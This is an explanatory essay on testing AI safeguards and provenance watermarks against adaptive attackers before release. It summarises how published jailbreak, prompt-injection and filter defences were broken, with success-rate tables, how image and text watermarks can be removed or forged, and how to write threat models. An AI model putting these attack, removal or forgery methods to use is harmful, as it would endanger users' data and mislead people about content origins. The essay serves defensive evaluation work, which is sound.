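# Testing AI safeguards and watermarks against adaptive attackers before release

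## What is tested, and what makes an attacker adaptive

Companies that release generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, add defences to them. Some defences are meant to keep the system from doing harm. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, or an email assistant ignores hidden text in a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Other defences mark the system's output so that people can later find out where an image or essay came from. Attackers try to defeat both kinds, so a company that wants to know whether a defence will hold has to have someone attack it before real attackers do. Engineers call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures.

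How much a test reveals depends heavily on how the red-teamers attack the defence. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks or edits, chosen without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for one particular defence and revises it based on how that defence responds.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a mechanism that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying planted instructions. Developers usually start with refusal training, in which they show the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust it until it refuses similar requests too. They often add filters, which are separate programs (typically smaller models). An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user, and either can stop the exchange.

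Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort attacks on safeguards by whose wishes the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help its developer wants it to refuse, usually content that is dangerous to the public. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user's wishes, for example by leaking the user's private data or deleting files.

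Refusal training is little help against injection, because the planted request may look innocent ("send this file to Fred"). So developers use other defences. Spotlighting marks off the untrusted material, such as a web page or an email, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Another defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model reads it last. A third trains the model on examples of injected instructions until it stops following them.

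None of these can be checked on every possible input, because a language model accepts any text. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

### Provenance mechanisms

A provenance mechanism shows where content came from. The best known is the watermark, a signal in generated content that people can't see but a matching detector can find. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word to thirteenth-century Italian paper mills, where a wire in the mould left a thin line visible against the light.

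With signed metadata, the provider attaches a small, cryptographically signed record of origin to the file, as in the open C2PA standard. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) contrasts this with a watermark, since the record sits in the file's metadata and leaves the picture itself unchanged. A forger would struggle to fake the record without the signing key. However, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the watermark used in Google's AI-generated images, points out that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose.

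The provider can also leave each output unmarked and store a fingerprint of it, a short string of numbers that is similar for similar images. It can later compare a suspect image's fingerprint with the stored ones, and the file contains nothing for an attacker to strip. But Gowal and colleagues find that wrong matches increase as the store grows, so a provider may have to delete old entries. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research, that keeping records of outputs raises privacy problems and can't cover open-source models, which people run on their own machines. Because the mechanisms fail in different ways, there is a decent case for using several at once.

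### How the two main kinds of watermark work

An image watermark of the kind Gowal and colleagues describe consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy with slightly altered pixels. The detector takes any image and returns a score for how likely it is to contain the mark. The developers train the two together on marked and unmarked images, adjusting both so that the detector makes fewer mistakes while limiting the visible difference between the copy and the original. During training, they also apply random crops, compression and colour changes to images between the encoder and the detector, so that the mark survives handling. Afterwards they choose the score above which an image counts as marked. The signal is learned by the networks rather than specified by an engineer. Someone who computes the right tiny change to an image can change the detector's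 result, which is a well-known weakness of such networks.

A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at most points several tokens would fit. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a fresh split at every step. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens a little before the model picks. This tilts the choice towards green when many tokens are about equally good, but the model still picks a token that is far ahead of the rest. If the provider mixes a secret key into the seed, outsiders can't reproduce the lists. The detector needs only the text and the key to rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

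Take a text of 100 words, and treat each word as one token. A person who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about 50 times, by chance. Suppose the detector counts 70. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the excess with

$$z = \frac{2\,(G - T/2)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $G$ the number of green ones. Here that gives 2 × 20 / 10 = 4, or four standard deviations above what chance would produce, and unmarked text scores that high only about 3 times in 100,000. Length matters a great deal. Seven green words out of ten is the same proportion, but chance alone produces at least seven about one time in six. Mustafa Ocal, a researcher interviewed in FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?*, compares the reasoning to a casino's: a player who gets blackjack in every other hand out of a hundred, where 5 per cent would be normal, is probably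 cheating.

Some text watermarks favour words on a list. The version Anthropic uses instead replaces the random choice between words such as "overcast" and "grey" with one determined by the key and the preceding words. The detector then checks whether the choices agree with the key. Both designs work only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is right, so neither design can mark that word.

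### Three testers and one watermark

Suppose three people test the same image watermark before its release. The first tries three edits separately on a thousand marked images: cropping a tenth off each side, compressing the file, and shrinking it by half. She counts how many images the detector still flags after each edit. She would use the same edits on any other watermark, so this is a static test.

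The second tester downloads a published attack, such as a program that tries to remove the watermark by redrawing the image with a different generative model. He runs it with its default settings and reports the result. This is a harder test than cropping, but the attack uses no knowledge of this particular watermark.

Only the third tester is an adaptive attacker. She reads the description of the scheme, works out what the encoder probably changes and what the detector must therefore respond to, and builds an attack around that. When the attack fails, she looks at how the detector's scores moved, forms a hypothesis about why it failed, and changes the attack.

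The second and third testers can be hard to tell apart, because many general-purpose attacks try thousands of variants and keep the best, and so respond to the defence in a narrow sense. Nasr and colleagues count such an attack as non-adaptive when the tester takes it unmodified from earlier work. This seems right, because the tester hasn't tailored the method to the defence, even though the inputs change with each try. An adaptive attack needn't be original. The same researchers adapted existing attack ideas to twelve published language-model defences, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

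*Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking*, a 2024 survey of text watermarks, describes adaptive attacks as those tailored to a scheme by someone with full or partial knowledge of it, and notes that researchers rarely used them in evaluations. For images, *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023) reports that an attacker who knew the algorithms and practised on keys they had generated themselves could remove every watermark in the study with little loss of image quality. It concludes that non-adaptive tests underestimate the attacker.

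The paper also says that a watermark that withstands adaptive attacks will withstand non-adaptive ones. That holds in principle, if the adaptive attacker is as good as possible. Real adaptive attackers miss some attacks, and Gowal and colleagues found that published evaluations had skipped edits as simple as flips and small rotations. The first tester's list is still worth running, and it takes little effort.

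### What the attacker is allowed to know

It was fair for the third tester to read the design, because cryptographers have long held that a tester should assume the attacker knows the design and lacks only the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers. In 1883 he argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system, so long as the key remains secret. Designs leak, or their inventors publish them, and replacing a design is slow and expensive, while replacing a key is supposed to be easy.

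*MetaSeal* (2025), a proposal for an image watermark that resists forgery, assumes an attacker who knows the full procedure for embedding and detection and has a collection of marked images, but doesn't have the internal parameters of the trained encoder and detector. The stated reason is that the algorithms are typically open source, while the trained networks run as closed services in the cloud. The parameters therefore serve as the secret key, though a little awkwardly, because a provider can train a new encoder but can't recall the images that already carry the old mark.

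Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much an attacker gains from knowing which words are green and which are red. They take a strict version of their watermark, in which the model uses only green words, and let the attacker change 200 words of a 1,000-word marked text. An attacker who can't tell green from red turns about 200 words red, which leaves a score of about 19. One who knows the lists can make each change turn two words red, because every word also determines the list for the next, and this lowers the score to 6.3. That is still above a threshold of 4, so the text stays marked. The simplest form of the scheme has no secret key, so anyone who reads the paper can rebuild the lists. With a key, a reader learns that the lists exist but has to find out what is on them some other way.

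Companies that keep their designs secret may find this too strict. Gowal and colleagues test against attackers stronger than the ones they expect, but because their system is proprietary, they aim mainly to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale.

### Accidents and enemies

A watermarked image goes through a lot without anyone wishing it harm. Phones resize it, messaging apps compress it, people add captions. Robustness is the ability to survive such ordinary edits, and security is the ability to hold up against a person who means harm. (Usage varies: Zhao and colleagues use "robustness" for resistance to deliberate removal as well.)

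Gowal and colleagues measure robustness by how well the detector does on average over a range of everyday edits, and security by how well it does in the worst case. Suppose a watermark survives 999 out of 1,000 possible edits, making it 99.9 per cent robust. People who edit pictures for ordinary reasons will very rarely use the one edit that removes it. But an attacker who wants the watermark gone will look for that edit and can then use it every time, which makes the watermark worthless against them.

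A fragile watermark can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues give the example of developers who want to keep AI-generated images out of their training data. Most of the people who posted those images had no reason to remove the watermark, so developers can use it to filter the images out.

A secure watermark must also resist forgery, which ordinary wear doesn't test. Removal means changing marked content so that the detector no longer flags it. Forgery means making the detector flag content that the provider's system did not produce, perhaps to pin something vile on the company. Robustness can make forgery easier. If the detector tolerates small edits, a user can generate a harmless picture, paint in something defamatory, and still have it flagged as the company's work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one detector can't fully serve both to find AI content and to assign blame, and suggest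 a tolerant check for the first and a separate, strict one for the second.

### Counting successes and failures

Two rates describe a detector. The true positive rate is the share of marked content that it flags. If it flags 950 of 1,000 marked images, the rate is 95 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 10,000 unmarked images, the rate is 0.1 per cent. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. According to Zhao and colleagues, it is standard to fix a low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, and then compare true positive rates. Even at that rate, a platform that checks ten million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

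A removal attack lowers the true positive rate on the attacked images. Testers have to measure forgery separately, because the ordinary false positive rate describes only content whose makers weren't trying to get it flagged.

The usual measure for safeguards is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once. The second matters more to an attacker who needs each answer only once. For example, a red-teamer might try 20 wordings of each of 10 harmful requests, making 200 attempts. If 12 attempts work, spread across 6 of the requests, the success rate is 6 per cent by attempt and 60 per cent by task.

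## Why tests with known attacks mislead, and why timing matters

A static test shows whether a defence stops the attacks on a list. Researchers learned from work on image recognition, some years before chatbots became the main target, that passing such a test can mean little. A neural network that labels photographs will often mislabel an adversarial example, an image with changes computed to mislead the network but too small for a person to notice. Many teams proposed defences and reported good results. Three later studies attacked those defences again.

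### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors believed, even against the first attacker. The fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

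One of the ten defences shows how a good score can mislead. Its inventors trained a network to put adversarial images in a separate class, and on pictures of handwritten digits it caught 98.5 per cent of the attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the protected network itself, so that the search avoided both the "adversarial" class and the correct one. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger on average.

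The second study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), showed that an attack can fail even when the network is still vulnerable. Attackers of image networks usually follow the gradient, a calculation of how the network's answer would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. The study examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, by design or by accident, for example by adding random changes or a step that has no gradient. Images that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them. After finding ways to estimate a usable gradient, the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

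An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is broken, and the score is the same either way. Athalye and colleagues list some signs of a broken attack. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that the steered attack missed, or if being allowed to make much larger changes doesn't help the attacker, the attack probably isn't working properly. Adversarial training, in which developers keep generating fresh attacks against the network while they train it, came out best of the defences. The new attacks didn't overturn its inventors' claims, though the network trained this way still labelled only 47 per cent of the attacked images correctly.

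In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from top conferences and broke all thirteen. They chose these defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they didn't drop any that proved difficult. All but one of the teams whose defences they broke agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team never replied.

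Many inventors had made the mistake of reusing an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Their work was to find the one or two parts of each defence that mattered and target those.

Progress since then has been slow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but scales badly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

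### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers largely ignored these lessons when they turned to language models. Most tested new defences either on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks and injections or with a general-purpose attack run on a small budget. In October 2025 the team, which included Carlini and Tramèr, published its own attacks on twelve well-known defences. USENIX Security lists the paper in its 2026 programme.

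For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Against most of the injection defences, they used a search in which one language model rewrote the most promising planted texts and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The attacker could query the target up to 800 times per task. Against four other defences, they used reinforcement learning. The attacking model was given the method section of the paper that proposed the defence and made five tries in a row, seeing the response and score each time. It was then trained to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. They used gradients against only one defence, because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. They also held a public contest, described below.

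The injection tests mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks with simulated email, calendars and chat, and encounters planted instructions. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rates in this table are shares of target tasks.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | Search, contest | above 95% |
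| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, contest | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction tuned on earlier jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for assistants with tools | Search, contest | 96% |
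| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out injected text | Search, contest | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Filters out injected text | Search, contest | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret word | Reinforcement learning | every case |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | Search, contest | 76%, or 95% with the design known |

For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2 per cent for AgentDojo's static attacks; the search reached 96 per cent. Nasr and colleagues ran the static attacks themselves on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and found success rates as low as 1 per cent, compared with more than 95 per cent for the search.

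Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, but a successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could carry out that request. Reminding the model of the request doesn't help it resist such an injection. The trained defences failed in a similar way. Their developers had trained the models to resist certain attacks, so a benchmark of similar attacks largely tests what the models have already practised.

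The figure of 1 per cent needs some care, because it depends on which model the defence was protecting. These are the rates with and without Spotlighting on four models:

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, Spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
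| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1 per cent comes from a model that its developers had already trained against injections, and that scored 5 per cent without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing even in the static test. A developer who tested Spotlighting only on the trained model could easily have credited the prompt with the effect of the training.

None of the static attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test on that model can't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. The adaptive search succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks without Spotlighting and 47 per cent with it, a difference the static test could not have shown. The gap may not last, because Nasr and colleagues say that their search varies a lot from run to run, and they expect a bigger budget to break this model too.

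### The contest

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. Each wrote text to be planted in something the assistant would read, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them which model they were attacking or that a defence might be in place.

The contestants and the search both attempted the same 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because there were hundreds of them and the search had one run at each combination. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

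The same contest looks very different when results are counted by attempt. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, only 0.4 per cent of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1 per cent on the same task without it. Contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON across the models, but a company that saw only the rate per attempt might reasonably conclude that MELON was working well.

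The rates per attempt are also rough. On several models, contestants succeeded more often against Spotlighting than against no defence, for instance 43.7 per cent compared with 28.8 per cent on Gemini-2.5 Flash. This is probably because different people tried the two versions, or because the same people had practised by the time they reached the second, rather than because Spotlighting made the model that much weaker.

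### How far the results go

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence mainly on its own, while a careful company would use several together. Their closest test of layered defences placed a model with MetaSecAlign training behind each of the other injection defences, and the search still succeeded on 64 to 99 per cent of tasks. That test covered two layers at most, and a company might have four or five.

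Readers also can't rank the twelve defences by these figures, because the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ between defences. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the table, at 71 per cent, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 74. PIGuard may have stopped some attacks only because it blocks so much in general.

The study also left out a family of defences that may do better. In CaMeL, for example, the assistant draws up its plan before reading any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues skipped this type because their attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks, and they note that it suits only some kinds of work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that similarly put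 a fixed policy outside the model. Some of those systems' developers report nearly eliminating attacks on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo supplies only static attacks, so the scores alone aren't convincing. The design itself is a better reason to trust these defences, at least for tasks where the plan doesn't depend on what the assistant reads.

### What an attacker learns by trying again

In the twelve-defence study, the adaptive attacks had more tries, better feedback and more knowledge than the static ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from ICML 2026, helps to separate these factors. It sets language models to attack one another in 21 fixed scenarios. In one, a coding assistant has to protect a previous user's password. In another, an assistant that summarises reviews of a scientific paper must not accept a forged change to a reviewer's score. Three models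 took turns as attacker and defender, with five battles for each pairing and scenario, or 945 in total.

The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's verdicts. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues scored each battle twice, once as if it had ended after the first round and once in full.

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
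|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives a slightly higher range for the full battles, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent. In both sets of figures, a tester who allowed one attempt per scenario would have reported almost no failures, and the rates were still rising when the battles stopped.

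This doesn't yet prove that the attackers learned anything, because fifteen tries beat one by luck alone. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 per cent, which is close to Gemini's result. So Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios, in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only half could see what had happened before. Those with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. The numbers are small, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even 11 to nothing is hard to put down to luck, though.

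Their replay experiment is the most direct evidence against testing with attacks developed against other systems. They took the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them, unchanged, against all three defenders. The inputs worked again in 67 per cent of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 12 per cent against the other two. A public list of known attacks consists mostly of inputs that worked on other systems, so most of them will probably fail against a new system whether or not it has a good defence.

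The benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The attacking models sometimes refuse to attack, and they get only 15 rounds, compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The results also depend heavily on which model attacks: Opus broke GPT-5.4 in 16 of 105 battles, while GPT-5.4 broke Opus in 3 of 105. In a separate test on three scenarios, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds cut the attack success rate from 57 to 31 per cent, but companies can't count on that benefit if attackers can start a new session.

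### What a company can still repair after release

A company has to choose its defence first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Adaptive testing before release lets the company find and respond to at least some of their attacks before it commits to a design. This testing is more valuable when the defence is hard to change after release.

After release, a company can still change a lot about a safeguard that runs on its own servers. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Over six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 in 270 battles to 70. The forged review score went from 13 wins in 45 to none, but the password leaked just as often as before. A company could add a paragraph like that on the day it learned of the problem, but it couldn't take back an answer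 that a jailbreaker had already copied or an inbox that the assistant had already forwarded. If people have downloaded the model to run themselves, they decide whether to install the fix.

Watermarks are harder to repair, because a company cannot replace the marks on images already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google can update the detector of SynthID-Image as new attacks appear. But the detector still has to recognise the old marks, even if Google improves the encoder. By the time of their paper, Google had put SynthID-Image marks on more than ten billion images and video frames.

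Whether a flaw can be fixed therefore depends on where it is. Suppose people discover that rotating an image by three degrees hides its watermark. If the signal is still in the image and the detector misses it, the company can retrain the detector on rotated images. It will then also recognise images watermarked before the retraining, including those that someone has already rotated. The company can correct a badly chosen threshold just as easily, though this may not undo the harm to people wrongly accused in the meantime.

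If an attack destroys the watermark's signal, a new detector won't help. Suppose redrawing an image with another generative model removes the watermark. The company might build an encoder whose signal survives redrawing, but only new images will carry it. Images already released keep the weak watermark, and anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can still remove it.

Forgery can be worse, for example when an encoder adds nearly the same pattern to every image and an attacker works out the pattern from published examples and adds it to a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues describe this kind of problem as difficult to fix after release, because the company can no longer make the existing marks more varied or stop people from extracting them. A detector that checks only for the pattern can't tell the forgery from the millions of images the company generated, so it must accept both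 or reject both. A better encoder doesn't stop the forger, who can keep using the old pattern until the company retires it, and after that the detector no longer recognises the old images. If the company had stored fingerprints of its images from the start, it could reject the forgery by also requiring that an image match something it had generated.

A text watermark has a similar problem if its secret key leaks. The company can switch to a new key for new text, but it still needs the old one to recognise old text, and anyone with the old key can write text that passes as the company's.

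Even when a new encoder repairs a weakness, it adds another version that the company has to keep detecting. Gowal and colleagues warn that this takes more computing, complicates the decision about what to flag, and can carry a weakness from one version to the next. Suppose the company runs five detectors, one per version, each with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If they make their mistakes on different images, the combined rate is about 0.5 per cent. The company can lower that rate by making every detector stricter, but it will then miss more of the marked images.

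If a company publishes its encoder for others to run, some people will keep using the old version after the company improves the watermark, so new images may not carry the improved mark. Publishing a detector also lets attackers test their methods against it privately and without limit, and the company can't withdraw it.

I think that before release, a tester should worry far more about a weakness in the encoder than about an equally serious one in the detector.

 

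### Is the test too harsh?

One complaint about adaptive testing is that real attackers are weaker than the ones in the test. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, showed them the filter's confidence score, which many products would never reveal. They say they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, and didn't try to measure how hard it is. So the complaint is a fair warning against treating the 95 per cent figure as a forecast for real attacks.

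It is less convincing as a reason to skip the test. Where the search beat Spotlighting on Gemini, it typically needed about 14 queries, which an amateur could manage in an afternoon. The contestants had no inside knowledge and still broke every combination. An attack also needs a skilled inventor only once. In the replay experiment, inputs that had worked against a model worked again two times out of three, and resending them took no further skill.

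There is some evidence that secrecy helps protect a defence, although cryptographers disapprove of relying on it. Knowing how MELON works raised the search's success rate from 76 to 95 per cent on Llama-3.3 70B, and the detector that caught 98.5 per cent of uninformed attacks was useless against informed ones. But a 76 per cent success rate is already bad for the defence, and six of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested performed poorly even against attackers who didn't know they existed.

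Secrecy is also poor protection for a defence that can't be replaced. A company can install a new filter if the old one's design leaks, but if the design of its watermark encoder leaks, the images it has already marked stay vulnerable. It makes sense to test both with and without knowledge of the design, because the difference in results shows how much a leak would weaken the defence.

The strongest objection to this testing is that it delays release. Many defences need only stop casual misuse, and withholding them until they can withstand experts leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and MELON stopped most of what the contestants sent. With watermarks, the harm from delay is also permanent. If a company generates a million images a day and spends two months on further tests, about 60 million images go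 out unmarked, and no later detector will find a watermark in them.

A company can run an adaptive test and still release the defence, with a more modest claim about what it does. The test need not take long. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it is weak. For a filter that the company can update next week, a short test and an early release seem reasonable, provided the filter doesn't disrupt too much ordinary work.

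Whether to release an encoder depends on what the testers find. If experts can remove the mark but casual users can't, releasing the encoder is probably better than releasing unmarked images, because an image that loses its mark is no worse than one that never had it. If outsiders can forge the mark, the company may do better to wait, because forged marks would give people a new reason to believe that a genuine photograph was fake or that the company's system had produced something it never made.

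## Stating what the defence must withstand, and how success is measured

Before testing a defence, a company has to write down which attackers the defence should withstand and what counts as success for them. No test can disprove a claim as vague as "our watermark is robust". If a tester removes the mark by blurring the picture, the company can answer that nobody wants a blurred picture. If she removes it cleanly after 50,000 queries to the detector, the company can answer that no outsider will get that many. Both answers may be fair, but a company that can choose its criteria after seeing the results can explain away any result.

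### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Attackers usually want to remove or forge a watermark, but Gowal and colleagues list other goals, such as extracting the secret key or copying the encoder or detector by studying how it behaves. Zhao and colleagues consider extracting the key much harder than removal or forgery, but an attacker who has the key can usually do both easily.

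An attacker may also tamper with the payload, a hidden message that some watermarks carry, such as the number of the customer who made the image. If someone changes 4117 to 4118, the detector still flags the image as AI-generated, but the company blames the wrong customer. A test that only checks whether the detector flags the image will miss this.

Payloads also need their own measure of success. Gowal and colleagues distinguish the share of bits the detector reads correctly from the share of images in which it reads the whole message correctly. SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark offered to partners, carries 136 bits. If a detector read each bit correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read the whole message correctly in only about a quarter of images (0.99^136 ≈ 0.25), though redundant bits can correct some of the errors. A company that reports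 99 per cent accuracy should therefore say whether it means bits or whole messages.

As for knowledge, the usual assumption is that the attacker knows the design and lacks the key. Access takes more thought. An attacker might have no detector at all, one that answers yes or no, or one that returns a score. From a yes-or-no detector she learns little until she succeeds. A score that drops from 0.97 to 0.91 tells her that a failed edit was a step in the right direction. The number of queries matters for the same reason. (Who should get access to the detector is a decision for the release plan.)

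Some attackers also have copies of the same image with and without its watermark, and can isolate the watermark signal by subtracting one from the other. Gowal and colleagues say that such pairs make attacks significantly easier, especially on a watermark like theirs, which the encoder adds to a finished image. A partner company can make as many pairs as it likes by running the encoder on its own pictures, but a member of the public who sees only published images has none.

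One watermark may therefore need several threat models. A company might fill in two of them like this (the figures are invented):

| | Member of the public | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Remove the mark | Forge another customer's mark |
| Knowledge | The published design | The published design and its own payload |
| Detector | Yes or no, 1,000 queries | Score, 100,000 queries |
| Paired copies | None | Unlimited |
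| Computing | One graphics card for a day | $10,000 of rented time |
| Quality | No flaw that a casual viewer would notice | Some visible noise is acceptable |

The last row is easy to forget. Someone selling AI pictures as hand-made art needs them free of smudges, but a little grain may help someone pass off a fake photograph as a snapshot from a war zone.

### Claims that a test can refute

With the threat model settled, the company can state its removal claim precisely. Call a marked image $x$ and the result of an attack on it $A(x)$. The detector gives every image a score $D$ and flags it if the score reaches a threshold $\kappa$. The claim is that

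$$\Pr\big[D(A(x)) \ge \kappa\big] \ge t$$

for every attack $A$ that costs at most $B$ and lowers the quality of the image by at most $e$. The company sets the threshold so that the detector flags unmarked images at a fixed false positive rate $a$.

For example, $B$ might be 1,000 queries and a dollar's worth of computing per image, with $t$ at 90 per cent and $a$ at 0.1 per cent. A tester can refute this claim with one attack that stays within the limits and leaves the detector flagging only 60 per cent of a large sample of marked images. Failing to find such an attack doesn't prove the claim, because "every attack" includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

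The claim needs the quality limit $e$. Zhao and colleagues point out that no detector with a low false positive rate can withstand an attack that ignores its input. The attacker can discard the marked essay and submit another text, which the detector will rightly let pass. Without $e$, that would count as removing the watermark. An output that exceeds the limit should count as a failed attack.

A company also has to say which content the claim covers. A text watermark can't mark an answer that allows only one wording, and Zhao and colleagues require detection only where the output could have varied enough. That exception is reasonable, as long as the company defines it in advance and doesn't use it afterwards to discard every text whose mark disappeared.

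The false positive rate has two meanings. Zhao and colleagues use it to mean a limit on the probability that any fixed piece of unmarked content is flagged, over the random choice of key. For a trained image detector, engineers measure an average over a collection of unmarked images, which can hide errors concentrated in one kind of image. If one image in a thousand is pixel art and the detector flags all pixel art and nothing else, its average rate is only 0.1 per cent, even though it wrongly flags every pixel artist's work.

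The forgery claim runs the other way. Let $y$ be whatever the attacker hands in after spending at most $B$, and let $S$ be the set of things that the company's system really produced. The claim is that

$$\Pr\big[D(y) \ge \kappa \ \text{ and } \ y \notin S\big] \le f$$

for every attacker within the budget. Here $f$ should be very small, and it applies to the attacker's whole campaign. A limit on each try would be worth little to a company whose attackers can try a million times.

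Most of the difficulty lies in defining $S$. Zhao and colleagues include only exact outputs, which suits the strict check they recommend for assigning blame. For the tolerant detector, the company could also include recognisable copies. But if a harmless generated picture still counts as a copy after somebody paints in something defamatory, the claim doesn't cover the forgery that people have most reason to attempt.

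For a safeguard, the company needs a list of forbidden tasks and a standard for what counts as real help with them. With $h$ standing for a task drawn from the list, the claim is that

$$\Pr\big[\text{at least one answer gives real help with } h\big] \le s$$

for every attacker who spends at most $B$ on the task. This is the attack success rate by task. The claim needs a second half, that the system refuses at most a share $r$ of ordinary requests. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. The refusal limit does the same work as the fixed false positive rate of a watermark detector.

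Jailbreaks have no natural counterpart to $e$. Rando and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers usually had to stay within a small change to a given picture, which let researchers compare defences on equal terms. A jailbreaker can type anything, so the attacker's budget has to be nearly the only limit on the attack. A claim about a safeguard is close to meaningless if it doesn't state that budget.

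### Average case, worst case and a single threshold

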